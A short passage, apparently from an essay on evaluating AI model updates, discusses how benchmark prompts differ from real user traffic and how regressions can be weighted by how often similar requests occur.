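The last objection is that benchmark prompts differ from what people actually send. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent ordinary traffic. Counts of repairs and regressions have the same limitation, and 50 regressions on rare prompts may matter less than one on a common request. Developers can weight each item by how often similar requests occur, or rerun real tasks, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding work. Because customers use the model differently from staff, OpenAI treats that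 result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company.
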